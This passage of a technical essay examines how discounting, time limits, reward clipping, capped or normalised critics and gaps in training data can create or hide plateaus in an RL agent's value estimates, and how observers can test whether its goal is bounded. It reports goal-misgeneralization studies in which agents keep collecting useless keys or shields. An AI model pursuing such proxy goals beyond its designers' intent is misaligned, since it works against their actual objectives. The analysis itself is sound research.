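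*Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* (Ottenheimer, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found a much closer link between need and neural responses in rats. Thirsty rats chose between a portion of sugar solution and twice as much water. They preferred water at first and sugar later. In one version of the task, there were some trials where the rats could not tell which drink they would get until it arrived. In those trials, the responses of 71% of 210 neurons shifted in favour of sugar over the session. On average, these neurons responded progressively less to water and more to sugar. A combination of overall satiety and current preference between the drinks best explained the responses of most of these neurons.

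The difference may come from the tasks as well as the species. Fujimoto and colleagues' monkeys worked for different amounts of one liquid, while the rats had two drinks and their preference between them reversed. Each drink was equally likely on the trials where the rats' response to sugar grew, so as water became less attractive, sugar compared better with what they could expect. The growing response therefore doesn't mean that they needed more sugar. Someone who recorded only the response to sugar could easily miss that a need was being met.

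The neural response to a reward can also grow after an animal has just consumed that reward. In *Ventral Pallidum Cholinergic Neurons Respond to Reward and Signal Reward Value*, Gannon, Setara and colleagues (2026) gave mice free access to milk for half an hour before a session in which they could press a lever for more. The mice were less motivated to work for the milk, but neurons in the ventral pallidum responded more strongly when the mice received it. Anyone who assumed that a larger response meant a greater need would have concluded that the mice had become hungrier.

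### Why the recording site matters

These differences between sites begin with the first stages of taste. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues cite earlier work in which satiety had no effect on neurons in three early taste areas of the brain. Rolls reports in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* that neurons in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps control eating, responded to food only when monkeys were hungry. Someone who recorded only from the taste areas could wrongly conclude that a monkey's appetite had no limit.

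The same mistake is possible with an artificial network. One part might hold a value signal that never levels off, while a later part combines it with a measure of need before the network chooses an action. So the lack of a plateau at one site is weak evidence that a goal is open-ended. An observer should repeat the quantity sweep at several sites, including some close to where the network chooses an action, and then disable each site to see whether that changes when the agent stops.

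## Can discounting, time limits or a capped output create a plateau?

A discount factor, a limit on episode length or a cap on the critic's output can make an agent's value estimate stop rising after a couple of dozen apples, even if the agent has no limit on the apples it wants. Changing the setting responsible moves most of these plateaus, but a plateau caused by a target number of apples stays where it is. Checking this usually means retraining the agent, or at least training a new critic for it.

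### Apples within reach

Suppose that N apples are within reach of an agent that eats one per step and earns a reward of 1 for each. It never gets full. It has to wait one step longer for each apple than for the one before, so each adds γ times as much value:

$$V(N) = 1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{N-1} = \frac{1-\gamma^N}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9 the value can't exceed 10, and it reaches 90% of that ceiling at 22 apples. With γ = 0.99 the ceiling is 100, and it takes about 230 apples to reach 90% of it. A time limit has a similar effect even without discounting. An agent with T steps left can eat at most T apples, so V(N) is the smaller of N and T.

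| Apples within reach | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9, no time limit | 4.10 | 6.51 | 8.78 | 9.95 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| γ = 0.99, no time limit | 4.90 | 9.56 | 18.2 | 39.5 | 63.4 | 99.3 |
| No discounting, 20 steps left | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The last row is exactly what an observer would expect from an agent that wants 20 apples. The first row bends gradually, and an observer who knows γ can correct for that. When N apples are already within reach, one more adds γ^N if the goal is open-ended. Dividing each increase by γ^N then gives 1 for every apple. If the agent wants only five, the result drops from 1 to 0 after the fifth. But the correction also multiplies any error in the measured increase, by about 194 at 50 apples with γ = 0.9.

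The action gap, which here compares eating an apple now with waiting a step, is 1 − γ^N. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.1 for one apple and 0.995 for 50, so it is largest where the value curve is flattest. But an agent that wants only five apples and has eaten none also has a positive gap, no matter how many are within reach. An observer can tell the two agents apart by keeping plenty of apples within reach and varying the number already eaten. Only the bounded agent's gap falls to zero once it has eaten five.

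### When the discounting ceiling matters

If the reward at each step can't exceed some maximum, value can't exceed that maximum divided by (1 − γ). Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, propose this figure as an upper limit for a critic's output.

The ceiling flattens the curve only if the agent can get close to it. The Crafter agent trained with γ = 0.99, which puts the ceiling at around 100. The game has only 22 achievements, so discounting can't explain why the agent's value estimates levelled off near zero. The ceiling also depends on how fast the agent can collect rewards. If it could eat ten apples per step, the ceiling would be ten times as high, and if it could eat the whole pile at once, V(N) would be N.

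The value has no ceiling if the reward grows without limit as the agent's stock grows. In the toy world, the holding reward gives a value of 10n + 100, which is a straight line despite discounting. A storage limit restores the ceiling. With a tank of 9 units, the reward can't exceed 9 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the value can't exceed 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90, which is where that agent's value levelled off.

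Whether the value has a ceiling also depends on how the agent discounts. The rule that fitted Hori and colleagues' monkeys divides a reward by 1 + kD after a delay of D. With k at 0.1, 10 apples are worth 7.2 in total, 100 are worth about 24 and 1,000 are worth about 47. Each extra apple adds less, but the total has no upper limit.

### Time limits and what the critic knows about them

Whether a time limit caps the value depends on what the training code does when time runs out. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two cases. If the limit is part of the task, later rewards don't count, so the limit caps the value. If designers use the limit only to restart the agent in varied situations, the code should add the critic's estimate for the last state, as if the episode had continued, which removes that cap. With this correction, Pardo and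 colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million. They describe leaving out the correction as a common mistake, so an observer should check whether the code includes it.

The critic also needs the remaining time as an input. Pardo and colleagues compared two critics on a pole-balancing task with a limit of 1,000 steps. The critic with this input learned a value that declines towards the end, while the one without it learned a constant value.

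With apples, a critic that lacks this input would smooth out the sharp corner at 20. Suppose it trains on every size of pile equally often with each number of steps left, from 1 to 20. Its most accurate estimate for each pile is then the average over those steps, which is 4.5 for 5 apples, 7.75 for 10, and 10.5 for 20 or more. The twentieth apple adds only 0.05, so the curve looks like diminishing returns. More training can't remove the error. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) proves that if a critic can't distinguish two remaining times, at least one of its estimates must be wrong by at least half the difference between the true values. With 40 apples within reach, the true value is 20 at the start and 1 at the last step, so one estimate is off by at least 9.5.

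If the critic receives the remaining time, the bend should move as the episode goes on. At step 12 of 20, 8 steps are left and the curve should bend at 8 apples. It would bend in the same place for an agent that has a target of 20 apples and has eaten 12. To separate the two explanations, an observer needs base states in which the agent has spent some steps without eating. If it has eaten only 3 apples by step 12, the time limit still puts the bend at 8, whereas a target of 20 in a longer episode would put it at 17.

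### Clipped rewards

Atari games are a standard test for reinforcement learning, but their scores are on very different scales. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) lists maximum scores from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. To train the same design on several games, *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. Many later programs also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1.

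Under this rule, the size of a reward stops mattering. A ghost in Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points, but the agent receives 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that the agent therefore learns to maximise how often it is rewarded instead of the total. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, in which knocking down one pin earns as much as knocking down all ten.

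In a quantity sweep, clipping makes value plateau as the points per ghost increase, but value can still rise with the number of ghosts.

This plateau accurately reflects the reward the agent learned from. In the toy world, suppose the designers clip the holding reward at 5. The agent then earns as much for holding six units as for holding five, and its action gap falls to zero at five. As with the tank of 9, its rewards differ only by a constant from a threshold agent's. An observer who called the goal bounded would be right about what training rewarded, but wrong about the original scoring rule. This difference can affect how well the agent plays. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping makes some games, such as Bowling and Skiing, impossible to solve, and imposes a performance ceiling in others.

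### Critics with a limited range

Some designers pass a network's final number through a function with a fixed range, such as the sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, or tanh, which runs from −1 to 1. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that tanh(3) is about 0.995 and tanh(4) about 0.999. It is discussing a network's actions, but the arithmetic is the same for a critic. If a critic outputs 100 × tanh(z), its value estimate rises only from 99.5 to 99.9 as z goes from 3 to 4. (Normalisation layers inside a network can also limit its output on unfamiliar inputs.)

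Bolychev and colleagues suggest either clipping the critic's output at the discounting ceiling or calculating it as the ceiling minus |x|, where x is the network's final number. The second method could produce a false setpoint. If x went from −3 to 3 as the number of apples grew, the output would rise to the ceiling and then fall. Training would correct this for the amounts it covered, but might not for larger ones.

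Other critics, called categorical critics, have a limited range because they output a probability for each of a fixed set of possible returns. The value estimate is the average of those returns, weighted by probability. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) introduced a well-known version called C51, which uses 51 returns spaced evenly from −10 to 10, a range chosen after preliminary experiments on five Atari games. During training, any return above 10 counts as 10. With rewards of at most 1 and the usual γ of 0.99, true values could go as high as 100. In the apple example, this critic's estimate would level off at around 11 apples, while the true value kept rising.

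C51 nevertheless played far better than DQN, the earlier Atari program on which it was based. Its median score across 57 games was 178% of the human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN. The apple example shows one reason why an agent may keep collecting at the cap. Eating now is worth 10 and waiting a step is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so the critic still gives eating the higher value. But it also gives an apple worth 1 and an apple worth 3 the same value, 10. A cap can therefore affect what the agent does as well as what an observer sees. Bellemare and colleagues report that a similar cap made DQN significantly worse at most games.

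Categorical critics are now widely used, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Chang, Osa and Harada explain in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that a narrow range of values cuts off high returns, while a wide one spreads a fixed number of categories too thinly. They let the agent learn its own range, and in some simulated robot tasks, such as making a cheetah run, the range kept widening throughout training. An observer with copies of such an agent saved at different stages could check whether the plateau rises with the range.

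A cap doesn't always distort the estimates. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) proves that if the bounds never exclude a true optimal value, clipping every update to them still leads to the correct answer. Comparing the height of a plateau with the top of the critic's range is therefore a useful check. If the plateau is well below the top, a cap on the final output is probably not the cause. If it is at the top, the cap is a possible cause but not the only one. With γ = 0.9, for example, discounting alone would make a C51 critic level off near 10.

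An observer can also read the number that goes into the sigmoid or tanh. If that number keeps rising, the network still responds to the extra apples, but the goal may still be bounded. In SAI's formula for the probability of winning at Go, the number inside the sigmoid grows in proportion to the lead, even though the goal is only to win. The observer needs to know whether the true returns would go beyond the output range.

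Sometimes designers clip only the numbers that the critic learns from, so there is no final squashing to undo. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) does this and leaves the critic unclipped when it trains the actor, because clipping there would remove the gradient, the signal for how to adjust the network, whenever an estimate went out of bounds. If the bounds were too low, the critic would learn a plateau from its training targets, and its raw output would be flat too.

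### Compressed values

Pohlen and colleagues wanted to train on unclipped Atari scores, so they had the network learn a compressed version of each value instead:

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\big(\sqrt{|z|+1}-1\big) + 0.01z$$

Compression turns a value of 10 into about 2.4, 100 into about 10 and 1,000 into about 41. Going from 0 to 10 raises the output by 2.4, but going from 990 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.26. A sweep of the raw output would therefore show diminishing returns even if the true value rose in a straight line. It wouldn't show a true plateau, because the function's last term makes the output rise by at least 0.01 for every point of value. By 2021 compression had become the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, according to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

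Reversing the formula recovers the original scale, but only approximately if the environment involves chance. Suppose an action leads to a return of 0 or 100 with equal probability. The network learns the average of the two compressed values, which is about 5.0, and decompressing that gives about 32 instead of the true average of 50. If larger amounts involve more risk, the decompressed curve could still bend.

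### Moving the bend

The most general control is to change γ and see how the bend changes. The table gives the number of apples at which another apple adds less than 0.1 to the value estimate.

| Cause | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting alone | 22 | 230 | 2,302 |
| Output capped at 8 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| Time limit of 20 steps | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Target of 5 apples | 5 | 5 | 5 |
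| Target of 60 apples | 22 | 60 | 60 |

A bend caused by discounting moves outwards as γ rises, while one caused by a cap moves inwards, because larger values hit the cap sooner. Bends caused by a time limit or a target do not move, so telling them apart requires changing the time limit as well. The last row shows why two values of γ may not be enough. At 0.9, discounting flattens the curve long before the agent reaches its target, so the bend moves when γ rises to 0.99. Someone who tested only those two values might call the bend an artefact, but a third value would show that it had settled at 60.

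*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact condition for Cao and colleagues' result on two discount factors when only γ differs. Apart from constants, no function of the state can have an expected next value that is the same whatever the agent does. The toy world meets this condition, which is also the condition for identifying a reward that depends only on the state. Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the reward depends partly on something the agent can't influence, such as rainfall, this test can't recover the full reward, however many agents with different discount factors it compares.

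A retrained agent may behave differently or acquire a different goal, and training can become less stable as γ approaches 1. Pohlen and colleagues needed an extra term in their training objective to keep learning stable at γ = 0.999.

In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019) recorded a trained agent playing the Atari game Centipede, saving its rewards and the activations of one of its last layers. They then trained a separate critic on these recordings, leaving the agent unchanged. The critic took γ as an extra input so it could estimate value at any discount factor, and it was only slightly less accurate than critics trained separately for each γ. An observer could use this method to run the same sweep at several discount factors while the agent's policy stayed fixed. The results would describe the reward that this policy collects, which may differ from what the agent's original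 critic learned.

### Agents that nobody can retrain

Training a new critic requires recordings of the agent's rewards as well as its behaviour. An observer who lacks these recordings could still vary the environment, for example by letting the agent eat two apples per step. If discounting alone caused the bend, it would then appear at roughly twice as many apples, whereas a bend caused by a target would stay at the same number.

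If the observer doesn't know γ, inferring the reward from behaviour becomes unreliable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that with the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit an agent's behaviour may not include the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that if an agent doesn't discount by a constant factor per step, its behaviour can fit two rewards that have different optimal policies under constant-factor discounting.

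Combining the critic with the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal an artefact either. Cao and colleagues prove that an accurate value function and a softmax policy together determine the reward. But, as with reward shaping, any value curve is compatible with the same policy, so an observer who used a capped curve in the calculation would still get a reward function, with no sign that the curve was wrong.

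The action gap is more useful here, especially if the observer can run a simulator. For a critic capped at 10, with γ = 0.99 and 100 apples within reach, adding the real immediate rewards to the critic's discounted estimates gives a gap of (1 + 9.9) − (0 + 9.9) = 1 between eating an apple and not eating. The true gap is 0.63, so the calculated gap is too large but has the right sign. The sign is right because eating is rewarded immediately. If the agent had to pick apples now and eat them later, both immediate rewards would be zero and both later states would be at the cap, so the calculated gap would be zero even if the agent's goal had no limit.

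## Can gaps in the training data create or hide a plateau?

A critic learns from the situations its agent gets into, and an agent that stops at a target rarely ends up with far more than the target amount. The critic therefore has the least data on the amounts where a plateau should appear. At those amounts, its output depends mainly on how the network extrapolates. Some networks continue the last trend in their data, which can hide a plateau, while others level off or drift back to an average, which can create one.

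### How little surplus an agent sees

Suppose the toy world's agent with a target of 5 has learned its task and trains in episodes of 20 steps. In 1% of the steps where it should wait, it takes a unit by mistake. It reaches five units after five steps and then mostly waits, so about 5% of the states in its training data have six units, and about 0.2% have seven or more. An open-ended agent in the same episodes passes through every amount from 0 to 19. A sweep over that range would stay within the open-ended agent's experience but go far beyond that of the agent with the target.

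The bounded agent overshoots more often early in training. But PPO and similar methods learn only from recent episodes, so later training can overwrite what the critic learned from those overshoots.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those it meets by following its own policy. Off-policy states are within its reach, but it normally avoids them. Unreachable states are possible under the rules of the game, but no policy leads to them from the usual starting point. For the agent above, seven units is an off-policy state. Five units at the second step of an episode is unreachable, although five units later on is the most common state. A sweep that edits only the amount creates many unreachable combinations of amount and step.

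Even a small departure from the training data can sharply reduce an agent's reward. Witty and colleagues trained an agent on Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player scores by travelling along line segments. When they filled in one segment before the start, the agent earned only about a tenth of its usual reward, even though it was slightly closer to finishing the level.

### Networks that continue in a straight line

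Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The output of such a network is made up of straight pieces joined at bends. Training places the bends where the data follow a curve, and the output continues in a straight line beyond the last bend.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly linear almost as soon as the data end. They trained networks on several curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. Their proof covers infinitely wide two-layer networks that learn in tiny steps, but experiments gave the same result for networks of various depths and widths.

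In the toy world, a gap in the training data can hide a plateau. Suppose the critic for the agent with a target of 5 and a distance penalty has learned the correct values for zero to three units but has not been trained on larger amounts. Value rises by 1.9 between two units and three. If the critic extrapolates at that slope, it outputs 0.9 at four units, 2.8 at five and 4.7 at six, when the true values are 0, 0 and −10. These outputs would make the agent's goal look open-ended. An observer who knew the reward rule could spot the error, because values can't be positive when the agent only ever receives penalties.

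The error can also spread to the estimates for amounts that are in the data. Many critics learn partly from their own estimates, so the training target for three units is −1 plus 0.9 times the estimate for four. Suppose every episode is cut off at four units and the training code fills in the critic's estimate for that last state, as Pardo and colleagues recommend for artificial time limits. If the critic extrapolates in a straight line, its estimates stop changing only when they reach 10n + 50 for n units. At three units, for example, −1 + 0.9 × 90 = 80. This is the open-ended agent's value function under the holding reward, minus a constant. As with the tank of 9, the two reward rules differ only by a constant over the amounts in the data, so nothing in the data distinguishes them.

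*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes a related problem in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from fixed recordings. Some learning rules use the highest estimate among all possible actions, including those missing from the recordings, so overestimates spread from one state to the next. An agent that can act would try the overvalued action and correct its estimate. In the toy world, an agent that overvalued a sixth unit would take one and lose a point, but an agent that undervalued it would have little reason to try it. When an agent learns by acting, false plateaus should therefore last longer than false rises, if its episodes are long enough for it to overshoot.

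Straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can learn to extrapolate a linear function correctly if its training inputs extend from zero in every direction. In their tests, networks did worse when some inputs were always positive or one input never changed. Raw counts are never negative, so even the open-ended agent's straight line might be wrong beyond the data, unless the designers shift the counts to centre them on zero.

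A network can also learn a curve with a corner if the data include both sides of the corner. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the distance from zero, which falls in a straight line and then rises in another. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner continues both lines almost perfectly. The training data for a setpoint goal's critic likewise need to include some amounts above the target. If the toy world's critic were trained only on amounts from zero to five units, its last slope would be zero, so its estimates would stay flat beyond five. That would be correct for a threshold goal but wrong for a setpoint, where value drops to −10 at six units.

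Other kinds of unit behave differently. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3. One used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. That network rose on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side. It reached about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 GELU networks of various sizes, 14 rose on both sides and the other levelled off on one. A network of sigmoid units levelled off on both sides, at about 20 and 23, although the function itself keeps rising. A sweep of that network would show a plateau caused by its hidden units, even though its output had no cap.

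### Networks that drift back to an average

Networks with complex inputs, however, often move toward a constant prediction as inputs get further from the training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which tested image and text networks on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as rotated digits and noisy photographs. The constant was usually near the best single guess for the whole training set. For a critic trained on squared error, that guess is the average of its targets.

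Kang and colleagues trace this to how signals pass through the layers. A trained network's weights respond strongly to the patterns in its training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the network's biases, the fixed numbers each layer adds regardless of the input. Together, these biases produce roughly the best constant guess. They also found exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool a network.

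An open-ended agent can look as if it had a setpoint when its critic's output drifts towards the average training target on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the critic receives pictures in which the agent's units appear as objects, and it trains on zero to five units, equally often, with the holding reward. Its targets range from 100 to 150 and average 125. If its output drifts towards 125 above five units, the output peaks at five and then falls. The table compares this with the straight-line case, using an invented drift rate that halves the remaining distance to 125 with each extra unit.

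| Critic | n = 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 5, true value | −1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Target 5, trained on 0 to 3, continues in a straight line | −1 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Open-ended, true value | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Open-ended, trained on 0 to 5, drifts to its average | 130 | 140 | 150 | 137.5 | 131.3 |

Anyone who judged the two agents by these critics would be wrong about whether each one's goal is bounded. The peak at five units falls where the training data end, so a peak or plateau that starts at the edge of the data is especially suspect.

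Rocha and colleagues argue that straight-line growth is typical of networks with a few numbers as input, an unlimited output and no normalisation, while drift is typical of networks with complex inputs, normalisation layers or outputs confined to a fixed range. They add that drift can be harder to notice, since a plausible middling value looks less suspicious than a number that keeps growing.

### Critics with layer normalisation

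Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer to a standard size before passing them on. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used it to stop critics from giving huge values to actions that their data didn't contain. They show why it limits the output:

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\| \le \|w\|$$

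Here ψ is the vector of normalised activations, scaled so that its length is at most 1, and w is the vector of weights in the last layer. However extreme the input, the output can't exceed the length of w. In a demonstration, networks were trained to predict a point's distance from the centre of a circle, using only points inside the circle. Outside it, an ordinary network's predictions kept growing, while those of a network with layer normalisation stayed bounded.

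In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a similar result for infinitely wide networks with a single layer norm anywhere inside them. In their experiments, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones soon levelled off, even when the true function was a straight line. They point out that a bounded prediction can be wrong. It would be wrong for the toy world's holding reward, whose true value rises by 10 per unit indefinitely.

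The limit can also be too loose to matter within the range an observer cares about. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) reports a test of critics trained on recorded behaviour. In a simulated hopping task, the recorded actions averaged 62% of the largest possible size, while the actions the critics valued most averaged 95% without layer normalisation and 94% with it. In both cases, the estimated value had kept rising until the actions were almost as large as possible.

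The same paper found that multiplying the rewards by a large constant, combined with layer normalisation, lowers the estimates outside the data relative to those inside. Scaling the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so two agents with the same goal could have different curves beyond their data because one designer counted reward in points and another in hundredths of a point. The paper also describes training critics to give very low values to impossible actions far outside the normal range, so that estimates slope downwards from the edge of the data. This makes sense for an agent that can't test its guesses, but giving large amounts very low values in the same way would produce a false setpoint.

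Some methods combine layer normalisation with other ways to limit overestimation. *WOMBET* (2026) trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ most where there is little data, so the lowest falls furthest below the average there. Suppose an open-ended agent has two critics that both estimate 150 at five units, but estimate 140 and 180 at six. The average rises to 160, while the lower estimate falls to 140.

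### Flat estimates inside the data

A critic's estimates can also be too flat across states within its normal experience. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this value flattening in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They checked critics by restarting the agent many times from the same state and averaging the rewards that followed. These averages often changed sharply from one state to the next while the critic's estimates barely moved.

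Part of their explanation concerns tasks in which the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting. Every state in an episode then has the same training target, the final reward R. If the critic's estimates over an episode have the average v̄, its average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar v-R)^2+\text{variance of the estimates}$$

The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from v̄, so it is above zero whenever the estimates differ. Within any one episode, a flat series of estimates therefore has a smaller error than a varied one with the same average. With enough episodes and a flexible enough network, the correct values would still give the lowest error overall, so flattening results from too few episodes or too inflexible a network.

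Li and colleagues found the same pattern in FrozenLake, a game where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. As they enlarged the grid without changing the training settings, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate. A sweep in a large environment could likewise miss a real rise in value, even at amounts that were in the critic's training data.

### Agents that keep collecting after they have enough

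Gaps in training also affect whether an agent learns to stop. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested this in Keys and Chests, a maze game in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key, so an agent never needs more keys than there are chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, which made every key worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents regularly collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed their reward. Some got stuck trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they already held.

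Shah, Varma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Monster Gridworld (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022). The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster hits it. It can also pick up shields. When a monster hits a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear, so shields are useless once no monsters are left.

One group of agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step tests, these agents usually destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both of these groups collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random. Shields never earned a direct reward in the 25-step episodes, so the agents trained on them had the information they needed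 to value shields only as protection. But they had little practice in situations where the difference between protection and reward mattered.

Training data can have gaps in things other than the number of steps. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked examples of arithmetic problems with two unknown variables each. Each example included questions about both values before the answer. Gopher produced the right number of questions for new problems with one or three unknowns, but when a problem had none, it still produced at least one, such as a question about the value of the number 6.

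In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent learned restraint after experiencing the consequences of excess. In Tree Gridworld, the agent receives reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. The agent was clumsy at first, so trees were plentiful and chopping faster always brought more reward. As it improved, it cut down nearly all the trees and then received almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained and to chop when there were seven or more. Shah and colleagues measured its tendency to chop at each number of trees, which amounts to a quantity sweep of the agent's behaviour.

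Neither study plotted a critic's output against the number of keys or shields. We therefore don't know whether the estimated value kept rising with each useless key or levelled off while the actor went on collecting. Researchers also designed many of these environments to produce this kind of failure, so the results don't show how common it is.

### Choosing training levels by regret

A few training episodes with a surplus might not be enough to teach an agent to stop taking units. Suppose the toy world's agent usually trains in five-step episodes that start from zero, but 1% of its episodes start with five units and continue without limit. An agent that never stops taking units loses 1, then 2, then 3 and so on in those episodes, for a discounted total of 100. Averaged over all episodes, that is a loss of only 1 point. Training that ends slightly short of the best average score could leave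 this fault in place.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues propose choosing training levels that expose such faults. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible score minus its own. In their method, one part of the program searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. In the toy world, it would pick the episodes that start with five units, where the agent's regret is 100. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum must also score close to the best possible on any mix of levels, provided that it can do well on each.

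One experiment compared ordinary and regret-based training on a version of Keys and Chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents needed about 10% of levels to have surplus keys before they learned not to over-collect them. The most flexible regret-based method succeeded at every proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000, when it was given the best possible score for each level.

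Without that information, the same method did worse than ordinary training. It used the agent's highest score so far on a level as its estimate of the best possible score. When chests are scarce, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so its estimated regret is small on the levels where it has most to learn. The method also has to be able to find levels with a surplus or create them through its edits.

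### Checking coverage before reading the curve

Before a sweep, an observer should count how often each amount occurred in training, broken down by anything else that strongly affects value, such as the time remaining or the supply still available. The critic learns little about the value of five units at the start of an episode from examples of five units late in one.

Comparing raw images would be a poor way to tell whether the training data covers a situation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that with more than about 100 input dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the dataset's convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every example. By that measure, nearly every frame of a video game would count as outside the data, including ordinary ones. Distance from the data is a more useful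 measure. *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function* (2022) finds that critics tend to be accurate inside the hull or near its edge, and that the possible error grows with distance from the data.

The observer can then limit the sweep to amounts that the training data covers well, or extend the coverage. Witty and colleagues describe putting an agent in unfamiliar states by making it take a few random actions, starting it from a position that a human player reached, or letting another agent play first. In the toy world, an open-ended agent could collect eight units before the bounded agent took control. To test amounts that no player can reach, the observer would have to change the simulator.

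No fixed share of surplus episodes is enough for every task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues' ordinary agents needed about 10% in Keys and Chests. A practical approach is to increase the share until the curve above the target stops changing.

A more direct check is to restart the agent many times from the same state, as Li and colleagues did, and average the returns. If the critic outputs 4.7 at six units but the average return from there is −10, the critic is wrong. This check requires a simulator and the true reward rule, and it measures the return of the current policy. If the actor has never had six units before, its behaviour there is also an extrapolation.

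If no simulator is available, the observer can compare several critics trained on the same data. Disagreement between critics that differ only in their random starting weights will reveal some unreliable estimates, but their estimates can also agree and all be wrong. Rocha and colleagues found groups of networks that made confident but wrong predictions far from their training data. Comparing critics of different designs, such as one with layer normalisation and one without, is more informative. A plateau that appears only in the normalised critic probably comes from the normalisation.

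### Does adding surplus states change the goal?

Training on surplus states might change the goal that the observer wanted to measure. Suppose an agent has never held more than five units but would keep taking more beyond that. After it trains on episodes that start with six or seven, it should learn from the penalties to stop. Its critic will now show the correct curve for a setpoint of 5, but the observer can't infer from that curve what the original agent would have done. This is a serious problem for someone investigating a system that is already in use, though it matters little to designers who plan to use the retrained agent.

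One alternative is to leave the actor unchanged and train only a new critic, as Sherstan and colleagues did for different discount factors. With the distance penalty, the new critic would distinguish the two agents, because it would learn a value of 0 at five units for an actor that stops there and −100 for one that never stops. But the critic learns from the designers' reward, so its curve shows how well the actor performs on that reward. The observer could also see whether the actor stops by just watching the recordings.

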